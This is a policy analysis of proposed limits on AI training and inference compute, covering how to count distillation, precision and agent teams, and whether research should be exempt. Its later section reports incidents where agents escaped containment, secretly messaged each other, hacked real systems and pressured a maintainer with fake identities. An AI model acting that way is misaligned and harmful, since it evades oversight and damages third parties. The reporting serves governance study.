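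The following example uses invented models. The teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens. It generates 5 trillion tokens. The student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, half from the teacher and half from people. Its developer then fine-tunes it on another trillion tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and generating text takes 2.

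| Step | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's pre-training | 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Student's fine-tuning | 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^23 |
| Teacher writes the synthetic text | 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 | 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's own training | 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

If the teacher's compute is not counted, the student is below every proposed cap. The EU's recital counts synthetic data generation, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just enough for a presumption of systemic risk. Aguirre's rule also counts the teacher's training, which brings the total to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The student is still legal at that level, but a teacher the size of GPT-6 Astra would put it at or over the limit.

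Neither the narrow nor the wide count measures what the student can do. If distillation cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of ten, this student performs like an ordinary model trained with about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The narrow count, which leaves out the teacher, is a tenth of that figure, and the wide count, which includes all of the teacher's compute, is nearly fifty times that figure.

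Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close the gap. The rule could cover a student model whenever it covers the teacher, or the threshold for students could be ten times lower. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the second option would forbid students whose own training used more than 10^26 FLOP. This lower threshold tracks ability better than Aguirre's sum does, but it depends on an official estimate of how much compute distillation saves, and the evidence ranges from 2.5 times to 50 times. The first option requires only a record of which models a developer used as teachers.

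Aguirre's sum can also ban small models that are weaker than legal ones. A teacher trained with 9.99 × 10^26 FLOP would be legal, but a weak student small enough to run on a phone would be illegal, because its own training and the synthetic text, added to the teacher's compute, push the total over 10^27. A law could exempt students much smaller than a legal teacher and still count the teacher's compute when it trains a successor of its own size. Models that filter data or grade answers during training raise the same problem, since their outputs affect the result and their training counts in full.

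Scher and colleagues set a much lower cap but count less computation toward it. They define a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to exclude training the teacher and generating synthetic text. Under their agreement, the student in the example would be below the 10^24 limit. Its developer would need permission, and inspectors would check the method of generating data against an approved list, but the teacher's size would not make the project illegal.

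### Enlarged models and discarded trials

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parameters and then training the result. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the technique. In one comparison, the enlarged models needed about half the usual compute, and training the original small model had taken 1% of the total.

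Adding the two stages together prevents a developer from avoiding the limit by keeping each stage below it, but does not account for the compute saved by enlarging a model. If the saving is one half, an enlarged model trained with a total of 6 × 10^26 FLOP may be as capable as an ordinary one trained with 1.2 × 10^27. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the American threshold for enlarged models, or cut it to a fifth of its level to allow for the largest savings.

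Adjusting a cap for model size seems a mistake. Enlarging a model is one of many ways to get more ability from the same compute, and a law that adjusted for it would also have to adjust for cleaner data and better training programs. Lowering the cap for everybody as methods improve would cover all of them. Distillation is different because somebody actually used compute on the teacher model, and a narrow count leaves that compute out.

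Under Aguirre's rule, compute used on trial models that people discard on their own judgement does not count toward the model they keep. If a program chooses the model automatically, compute used on the rejected trials seems to count, because different results would have changed the choice. Scher and colleagues count large automated searches over training settings when those searches update a model's parameters.

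A developer could exploit Aguirre's exception by having an employee approve the program's choice. The gain from picking the best of several similar runs is probably small, because large runs that follow the same recipe tend to reach similar losses. Developers gain much more from what failed trials teach them about training the next model, but no count of a single model's compute will capture that knowledge.

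### Arithmetic at different precision

AI chips can store numbers in formats from 4 to 64 bits. Using fewer bits makes each operation faster but less accurate, so the law has to specify whether a low-precision multiplication counts as much as a high-precision one. It also has to cover integer arithmetic, or developers could switch to it to avoid the cap. The 2023 executive order covered integer arithmetic by setting its threshold in "integer or floating-point operations".

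One option is to convert all operations into a "standard FLOP" using fixed weights. Another, used in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, is to count the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The last column below assumes that the 16-bit equivalent rises in proportion to the number of bits, as it does in the agreement's measure of chip capacity.

| Format | Possible "standard FLOP" weight | Count under the MIRI agreement |
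|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.7 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 1.0 | 1 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 | 1 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 | 2 |
| 64-bit | 1.33 | 4 |

Regulators could set such weights by comparing training runs that differ only in number format. With a raw count, a developer close to the cap would have some reason to prefer 16-bit arithmetic to 8-bit, because each 16-bit operation teaches the model slightly more. Weights would remove that incentive. But the most precise format in the second column counts less than twice as much as the least precise. That difference is trivial next to the effect of including a teacher, so a raw count with no discount for low precision is good enough.

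### The limits in the main proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. It lists their training caps as 10^24 FLOP in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two.

The figure of 10^25 is doubtful. It comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for a "pause button" on large training runs. They mention 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling cited in other regulatory proposals, and add that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". They argue for compute thresholds in general, because tests of a model's abilities cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, but they do not argue for this number.

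| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Lower tier | Models over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | 50 to 100 by mid-2025 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example only | None | At least 33 by mid-2025, including GPT-4 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Reporting from 10^25 | None by public estimates, though GPT-6 Astra is very close |
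| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 | As for Aguirre |

The last column uses the usual estimates of training compute. Astra may well be over Aguirre's cap already under his wider count. It would be if OpenAI trained it even partly on text that an earlier large model wrote or graded.

### Why 10^24

MIRI has explained its thresholds in more detail than anyone else. Its researchers wanted the highest limit that would not add substantially to the risk of catastrophe, and found that nobody could calculate it. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but there is no reliable method for estimating from loss a model's ability to do AI research or build weapons. Scaling laws also hold only while methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

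The proposal bases its limit on existing models. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The proposal treats neither it nor its larger rivals as dangerous in the relevant sense, and sets the limit at a third of that figure, about 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin.

The margin would probably narrow before the agreement took effect. MIRI expects that to be a year or two after the proposal, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After one year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, which is about what DeepSeek-V3 used. After two years, it would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The researchers accept that models trained at the limit may be much more capable by then, and they suspect that the true rate of improvement is faster. Their cap therefore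 depends heavily on the agreement's separate ban on research into better methods.

MIRI's researchers compare the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The comparison fits their beliefs, but it assumes there is a cliff. Even if there is one, the comparison supports a low limit without favouring 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. The researchers say they are not attached to the exact figures.

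One reader replied to MIRI that the limit should depend mainly on what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, which the reader thought possible, anyone could build it in about a day on a single H100, and no cap would help. MIRI's researchers considered enforcement but gave it little weight. Sixteen H100s, the most the agreement would allow outside monitored sites, would need 730 days at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of full speed, which is more typical of real training, they would need five years.

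The limit is lower than the compute developers have already used in some training runs, which is unusual for AI law but not for arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Their proposed agreement is milder because nobody would have to delete a model. Developers have released the weights of many large models, so a ban on using them would be impossible to enforce.

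### Old models and the post-training limit

The agreement sets a second, lower limit on post-training, which is any training after the first main run, to stop people from making existing models much stronger. All further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, and no such run may exceed 10^23 FLOP.

A fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP restricts the largest models most, which is presumably desirable. It equals about 3% of the original training compute for DeepSeek-V3, 0.5% for GPT-4 and 0.02% for Grok 4. But some fine-tuning methods work with as little as 0.1% of a model's original compute, so the limit would still allow real improvements to models of GPT-4's size. Miotti and colleagues' plan, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, has no fixed amount and instead requires a licence for any later modification that increases a model's capability. That rule is closer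 to the real concern, but someone has to test whether capability has increased.

### Why 10^27

Aguirre explains his choice of 10^27 in one footnote in Keep the Future Human. The figure was more compute than had been used to train any system at the time, and he would accept a higher or lower one as people learn more about how ability grows with compute. The cap was a little more than twice the compute used to train Grok-3, the largest model of early 2025 by public estimates.

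A limit just above the largest existing model has political advantages, because no company has to withdraw a product and only a few could reach the limit. But these advantages are not evidence that a runaway needs more than 10^27 FLOP, and Aguirre does not claim to have shown that it does. MIRI set its cap just below the compute used to train some strong models of its day, while Aguirre set his just above that of every existing model. Neither has a better estimate than the other of how much compute is dangerous, so the thousandfold difference between their caps comes mostly from how much each is willing to forbid while that amount is unknown.

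The cap, though unchanged, has also become tighter as training runs have grown. By late 2026 one model, GPT-6 Astra, had almost reached it on the usual estimates, so a law that set the limit at 10^27 would now stop the next increase in scale.

### The tier below the cap

In three of the four proposals, a lower tier begins at a hundredth of the cap. At that level, Aguirre asks only for reports, as part of his compute accounting, while Miotti and colleagues require a licence. ControlAI, which Miotti leads, would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that license developers and check their models before, during and after development. ControlAI would use benchmarks of general intelligence alongside compute to decide whom the rules cover.

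A regulator needs records of a model's ancestors to add up their training compute, and the lower tier keeps this manageable by exempting small models from reporting. If reporting starts at a hundredth of the cap, each unreported ancestor can add at most 1% of the cap to the total. Missing one or two matters little, but a developer who combined dozens of them could hide a meaningful amount of compute.

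In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and can be monitored. Before a run starts, the developer's government must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Two on-site inspectors, one from the United States and one from China, must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on the approved list. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoes them.

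A developer needs no permission for a training run below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week at full speed to perform that many operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident, and models of that size have so far been harmless. The agreement's definitions are weak, however, because they apply to each run and have no provision for adding successive runs together. A developer could train a model in 120 sessions of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each too small to need approval, and pass 10^24 in total. Inspectors who found out would presumably treat the sessions as one run, but including the word "cumulative", as the EU's drafters did, would make this explicit.

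## The inference cap: limiting how fast a system may run

A developer that has reached the training cap can still get more out of its model by using more compute on each task. The model can reason for longer before it answers, make many attempts and keep the best one, or run as a team of agents working on the same problem. None of this adds to the model's training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's compute threshold, the revoked American one and an emerging British code of practice, and found nothing about inference in any of them. Both Aguirre and Miotti et al. therefore want a second cap, on how fast an AI system may run.

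*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) illustrates the effect with an example that predates chatbots: AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind built in 2017. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the same network could search through thousands of continuations before each move, its rating was 5,185, far above any human player's.

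### What extra inference buys

Some of the best recent measurements come from *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which researchers gave AI agents increasingly large token budgets and recorded what they could do. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. For hacking tasks, the researchers estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

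Part of this is unsurprising, because longer tasks need more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from using more compute on the same task to get a better result, and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable growth in inference. The distinction matters a lot for forecasting but less for a cap, because an agent that can finish a 14-hour attack is more dangerous than one that has to stop after two hours, whatever the reason for the difference.

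The gains also depend on the task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra compute seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. Some reported plateaus may not be real, because, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, the rules of a test can prevent an agent from using a larger budget.

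Teams of agents can make good use of more compute than single agents can. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proofs that they are correct. A coordinated team made good use of extra compute up to about 1,200 model calls. For an agent working step by step, the limit was about 22 calls, after which it was better to start a second copy. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares independent agents with communicating ones, all running the same 27-billion-parameter model. Twenty independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Communicating teams kept improving for longer, and at equal cost, teams of ten overtook agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. The comparison probably favors the small model, because its cost is GPU time and Sol's is OpenAI's retail price.

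Adding agents can also worsen results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with teams organised in several ways, all on the same budget. Every kind of team did 57% to 81% better on financial analysis but slightly worse on a software benchmark where single agents were already strong.

The largest team of AI agents on public record belonged to OpenAI. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the team had around ten thousand agents working at once when it resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is unclear how much the team's size mattered.

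For a runaway, the important question is whether extra inference helps AI systems improve AI systems. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose job was to train other models. When agents used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens, the models they trained scored better on easier benchmarks, but the gains soon stopped on harder ones. The agents used the extra tokens to refine their first strategy when they needed a different one. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents of mid-2026, though a more capable agent might choose better strategies.

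### How far inference can replace training

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gave an early account of the exchange in 2023. A single inference usually takes about the square root of the compute that went into training, so a developer can multiply the cost of one answer by a thousand and hardly notice it next to the cost of training. Ord offers a rule of thumb for the result, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

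effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it performs like one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives nearly the same rate. A model trained with one order of magnitude less compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 25 times as much per answer, to perform equally well.

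A developer at the training cap could cheaply substitute inference compute for training compute on a single question. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^27 FLOP has about 2.9 trillion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes 5.8 × 10^15 FLOP. Matching a model trained with a hundred times more compute would take about 630 times that, or 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at full speed performs that many operations in an hour, for about $2. A company couldn't afford this for every customer, but it could easily afford it for the few questions it cared about most.

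Extra inference can replace training compute only over a limited range. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference can replace about 100 times more training, after which most abilities level off. In maths and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. MIRI found that the gains from inference plateaued in every generation of models it examined, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that further training can make a model capable of tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference. A law that capped only training would therefore still limit what models can do, but developers could partly offset the cap by using more inference.

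Developers can also use inference to make training data. They can give a model a long time to work out answers, train a successor to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It started from random play and within three days beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. Nobody knows how far the method would take a general model, and Ord lists several ways it could stall. Aguirre's wide count would add all of that inference to the successor's training total. If regulators used a narrow count instead, only the inference cap would slow the cycle, because the training cap wouldn't cover that inference.

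A developer facing both caps would probably train smaller models on more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that developers should do this when they plan to sample a model many times. With 10^27 FLOP, a developer could train a 1-trillion-parameter model on about 170 trillion tokens. Under the same inference cap, it could generate almost three times as many tokens per second as the 2.9-trillion-parameter model.

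### Why the limit is a rate

A cap on total inference would mostly penalize models for being widely used. If the law allowed each model 10^27 FLOP over its lifetime, a chatbot that kept 100,000 H100s busy would have to shut down after about 290 days, however harmless its answers were. A laboratory with enough chips could use the same allowance on a single project in a few weeks.

A cap on rate more directly addresses the speed that advocates fear in a runaway. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a system can perform at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, however many chips its owner has.

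The cap restricts how much computation a system does at once, which in practice limits the number of agents and the size of the models they run. Each agent can still be fast. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 1,000 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read, uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or two millionths of the cap.

Aguirre's definition, in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, starts from output compute, which is all the computation that contributed to an output, training included. The inference compute rate is the growth in output compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them:

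rate = (output compute of second output − output compute of first output) / time between outputs

Training compute is part of both totals, so it cancels out. What remains is the calculation that went into the second output alone.

A developer could exploit this formula by running a system at 10^21 FLOP/s for a day, holding back the result for nine more days, and reporting an average of 10^20. A statute could close this loophole by measuring the rate over each hour or day the system runs, whether or not it releases anything.

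### What counts as one system

Aguirre describes a system as connected neural networks and other software. He approximates the rate of a steadily running network as the total speed of the cluster it runs on. That works if the whole cluster is working on one problem, but most clusters serve many people at once.

Suppose 100,000 H100s serve a million unrelated customers. By the approximation, the service runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, right at the limit. By the formula, each conversation is a separate series of outputs with a rate of about 10^14 FLOP/s, because one customer's answer does not depend on the calculations behind anyone else's. Aguirre doesn't say which reading should prevail.

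The formula is better, because a million separate conversations about recipes and tax forms do not amount to a superintelligence. But the law would have to decide when computations are connected, and OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes shows how hard that could be. Agents could send messages only within their own group, but the researchers moved agents from one problem to another and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to carry insights between groups. Under Aguirre's tracing rule, this use of Codex would probably make all the groups one system. If a researcher had rewritten the insights by hand, the groups might have counted as several systems.

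Under a strict reading, the rule could also treat systems as connected when nobody meant to connect them. For example, agents read web pages that other agents wrote, and a provider may train its next model on today's conversations. A usable definition would ignore such slow, diffuse links. It might add together all the inference that one person or organisation directs at a common goal, and count copies as connected if they exchange results automatically. The number of models should not matter, because powerful AI systems already combine several models with other software (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). People could dispute what counts as a common goal, but courts are used to deciding whether separate actions belong to one plan.

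### The proposed limits in tokens and agents

Koopmanschap and Barten list an inference limit of 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's proposal and 10^19 FLOP/s in Miotti and colleagues' proposal, each with a lower tier at a hundredth of that limit. Scher and colleagues set no inference cap and instead rely on monitoring all but the smallest groups of chips.

The table converts these rates into text generation speeds. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 10^20 FLOP/s allows 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, enough for ten million simultaneous streams of text at 50 tokens a second each.

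| Rate (FLOP/s) | Role in the proposals | H100s at full speed | Streams, 10^11 active parameters | Streams, 10^12 active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | Aguirre's cap | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 10^19 | Miotti and colleagues' cap | 10,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10^18 | Aguirre's reporting tier | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^17 | Miotti and colleagues' licensing tier | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
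| 1.6 × 10^16 | Monitoring under Scher and colleagues | 16 | 1,600 | 160 |

Real systems would run fewer streams if the legal cap were based on the chips' theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, ten million streams become four million. Inference often runs below 40%, because a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Reading long prompts also uses compute.

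The number of chips needed to reach a given speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. In 16-bit arithmetic it would take about 400 B200s, so the figure of 100 seems to assume a low-precision format. Such formats are common in inference, and a law that didn't specify the precision would leave the number of B200s allowed unclear by a factor of four.

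### What the limits would stop

Neither cap would have stopped the Navier-Stokes project. OpenAI has not published the size of the model, but ten thousand agents, each running a model with 10^12 active parameters at 50 tokens a second, would together use 10^18 FLOP/s. That is 1% of Aguirre's limit and 10% of the limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues.

The limit can also be compared with human labour. AISI estimates that a week of a person's work takes an agent billions of tokens. If it takes one billion, the low end, a system at Aguirre's limit with 10^11 active parameters could do that work every two seconds, matching the output of about 300,000 people. A model ten times larger, running at 40% of full speed, would match about 12,000. The comparison is rough, since agents still fail at many tasks and some steps in a project have to wait for others. But 12,000 tireless engineers working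 on better AI would be a very large research effort, and it is hard to see why a runaway would need more.

A cap that held a system to the output of a thousand people would have to be about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the smaller model and 3 × 10^18 for the larger, before allowing for losses. Both figures are closer to the lower tiers in the proposals than to the caps. Aguirre's inference limit, like his training limit, seems to limit the most extreme uses. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow about a million copies of a model with 10^12 active parameters.

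The cap would stop a company from using all of its largest data centre on a single problem. The 100,000 Blackwell chips that trained GPT-6 Astra have a combined peak of about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so OpenAI could use at most 40% of them for one system. That share would fall as data centres grew. The cap might matter most in an emergency, when a laboratory with a promising self-improving system would be tempted to give it every chip available.

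### The cost to ordinary services

If the law counted everything a company serves from one model as a single system, the cap would restrict the most popular products. Suppose each user keeps one stream busy for ten minutes a day, and usage is spread evenly around the clock. Each stream then serves 144 people. At 40% of full speed, Aguirre's cap would allow about 58 million daily users on a model with 10^12 active parameters, and Miotti and colleagues' cap would allow fewer than 6 million. These numbers would be much lower for agents that work for hours.

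A provider could respond by dividing its service into isolated clusters, each below the limit. Its customers would barely notice, because each needs only a small part of a cluster. The provider would pay for some spare capacity and lose some flexibility in moving work between sites. But if isolation is enough to comply, the law may as well adopt the narrower definition of a system from the start, which exempts ordinary services. The cap would then restrict people with one enormous task, and some of those tasks, perhaps in medicine or physics, would be well worth doing.

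### Other ways to limit inference

Regulators could avoid the word "system" by limiting hardware instead. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require any cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 FLOP/s to hold a licence, track its hardware and know its customers. Because the licence applies to a facility whatever it runs, officials don't have to decide which computations belong together. But the licensee could use the whole facility for one task unless the licence terms forbid it.

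A stricter version would limit how many chips can work together. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, an article on a report about AI hardware, describes built-in limits on how many other chips each AI chip can connect to. Such limits suit training, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but teams of agents can work together by exchanging only text. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the 2023 American order covered clusters in a single data centre with 100-gigabit-per-second networking. At about 4 bytes a token, all the text a system could write at Aguirre's limit comes to only 16 gigabits per second. Agents in a dozen small clusters in different cities could therefore share their work over ordinary connections, and a limit on cluster size would not restrict them.

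Pistillo and Villalobos would count compute per request. When a request uses more inference than is optimal for a model of that size, regulators would convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 1,000 times the optimal inference counts as a 10^26 FLOP model. They designed this method for reporting thresholds, and it would work strangely as a cap. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would reach the 10^27 limit at about 25 times the optimal inference, which reasoning models routinely exceed. A long but dull job, such as updating an old program line by line, would be illegal for the same reason. Ord objects more generally that compute thresholds are supposed to identify dangerous models, and that counting inference makes a model's classification depend on how somebody uses it.

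Limits on each customer would be the easiest to introduce. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already count the tokens in every request and limit how fast each customer can send requests. A law could set a maximum for each customer and require providers to look for people who spread a task over many accounts. These limits would do little about open-weight models that people run on their own hardware, and Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms in the survey as adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Customer limits also would not restrain a developer that uses its own model to build the next one, because the developer is not a customer.

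## Whether research should be exempt from the training cap

A developer that uses its own model to build the next one is doing research, and laws on dangerous things often make exceptions for research. Governments that have banned nerve agents still let laboratories hold small amounts, and the EU's AI Act excludes models built purely for science. A compute cap could include a similar exemption that lets people train a model above the limit as long as they only study it. Neither of the two most detailed proposals has one. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human applies its cap to the compute behind any model output, regardless of who wants it or why. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above its limit, although officials could approve exceptions case by case.

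### Harm before release

An exemption makes sense if a model can't do serious harm until someone releases it. Opponents compare an unreleased model to a virus in a laboratory, which can escape without anyone releasing it. Several incidents in 2026 support the comparison.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces their behaviour to May, when the company was still training its new research models. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release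 tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, during 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to covertly add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of raising the alarm and found no resulting damage.

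The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. The programmer Simon Willison found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising" in that setting. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to invited customers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so it was not a secret prototype. But researchers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a research exemption would cover many models without safeguards.

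A cap at 10^27 FLOP would probably have allowed all of these models, since even OpenAI's research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents are therefore not evidence that larger models behave worse, but they do undermine the assumption that an unreleased model is contained.

One reply is that laboratories with poor containment should improve it rather than stop their research. Biologists study Ebola behind several layers of containment, and few people would ban their work. But unlike a virus, AI agents can search for gaps in their containment, as OpenAI's did for weeks. Containment will probably get better, but it has to improve faster than the models do.

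Containment also does not prevent the main danger that caps are meant to address, a runaway in which each model helps researchers design a stronger one. This could happen entirely inside one company, without any model being released or escaping, and a research exemption would permit it. This argument against an exemption is the hardest to answer, because the exemption would defeat the cap's main purpose.

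Companies already keep their strongest models to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who describe internal models far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in tests. People at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills on the record, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

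### How much would count as research

Most training at the frontier is research in the ordinary sense. Nobody fully knows beforehand what a large run will produce, and companies learn from each run how to do the next. OpenAI (2026) called the pre-release model in the Hugging Face incident an "internal-only research prototype". An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with what Mills describes as an unreleased "research" version of Claude. If the law exempted any model that a company kept for research, both of these models would qualify.

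A company could meet that condition without giving up much. It could keep an enormous model for internal use and sell the proofs, software and drug candidates it produced. It could also train smaller models on the large model's outputs and sell those.

Legislators could write a narrower exemption for models whose only purpose is scientific study. This would exclude most company projects, but few others could use it. A national laboratory might spend more than $1.4 billion, the rough cost of a run at 10^27 FLOP, on a model it could use only for research, but hardly anyone else would. For other developers, the exemption would mainly lead to disputes over what counts as scientific.

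### Judging purpose

Suppose two laboratories each train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP on the same data, one to study deception and the other to build a product. An inspector who counted every operation and read every line of code would find no difference between the two training runs, and the first laboratory could decide to turn its model into a product the day after training ended.

Courts routinely infer purpose from emails, budgets and contracts, and a domestic court could do the same for a training run. But this takes time and usually happens after the event. It works much worse between rival governments, which do not hand over their internal correspondence. A cap appeals to its advocates largely because an inspector can check a number without trusting anyone's account of their intentions, and an exemption based on purpose would lose that advantage for the very largest models.

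### Keeping the weights

A model made for study still exists when the study is over, and its owner or a thief could put it to other uses.

The law could require the laboratory to delete the weights. This would be a meaningful safeguard, since an honest laboratory would comply, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype after the Hugging Face incident. But compliance would be hard to verify. A compute-optimal model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP has about 5 trillion parameters, which take up 10 terabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a single hard drive, and no inspector can prove that nobody made a copy.

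Deleting a model also leaves its outputs intact. A company could use an exempt model to generate training data, delete the model as promised, and train a second model on that data. The exemption would then let the company get around the cap, unless the law counted the first model's compute toward the second's total, as Aguirre's rule does.

### Research exemptions in current law

The EU's AI Act has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models that somebody builds and uses only for science. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on any AI model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*).

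Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that Article 2(6) exempts a model only if its developer built it for science and uses it for nothing else. The Act would therefore still cover a general model that a company happens to use for research. The Act does not define scientific research, but it distinguishes it from research aimed at products. Pistillo borrows two tests, scale and purpose, from the EU's chemicals regulation, which exempts scientific research from some duties if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions.

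Some AI research passes both tests easily. In work on "model organisms", researchers deliberately give a model a fault, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and then check whether safety training removes it. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out a model's internal calculations. OpenAI did this with models similar in design to GPT-2, a 2019 model, after forcing most of their parameters to zero to make the remaining calculations easier to follow. A project to make better use of training chips would fail the test of purpose, because it aims to improve the company's products.

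Pistillo sees problems with defining exempt research by either its scale or its purpose. A limit on scale would exclude some real research, since pure science can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is unclear because a discovery about how networks learn may be used in a commercial model a year later.

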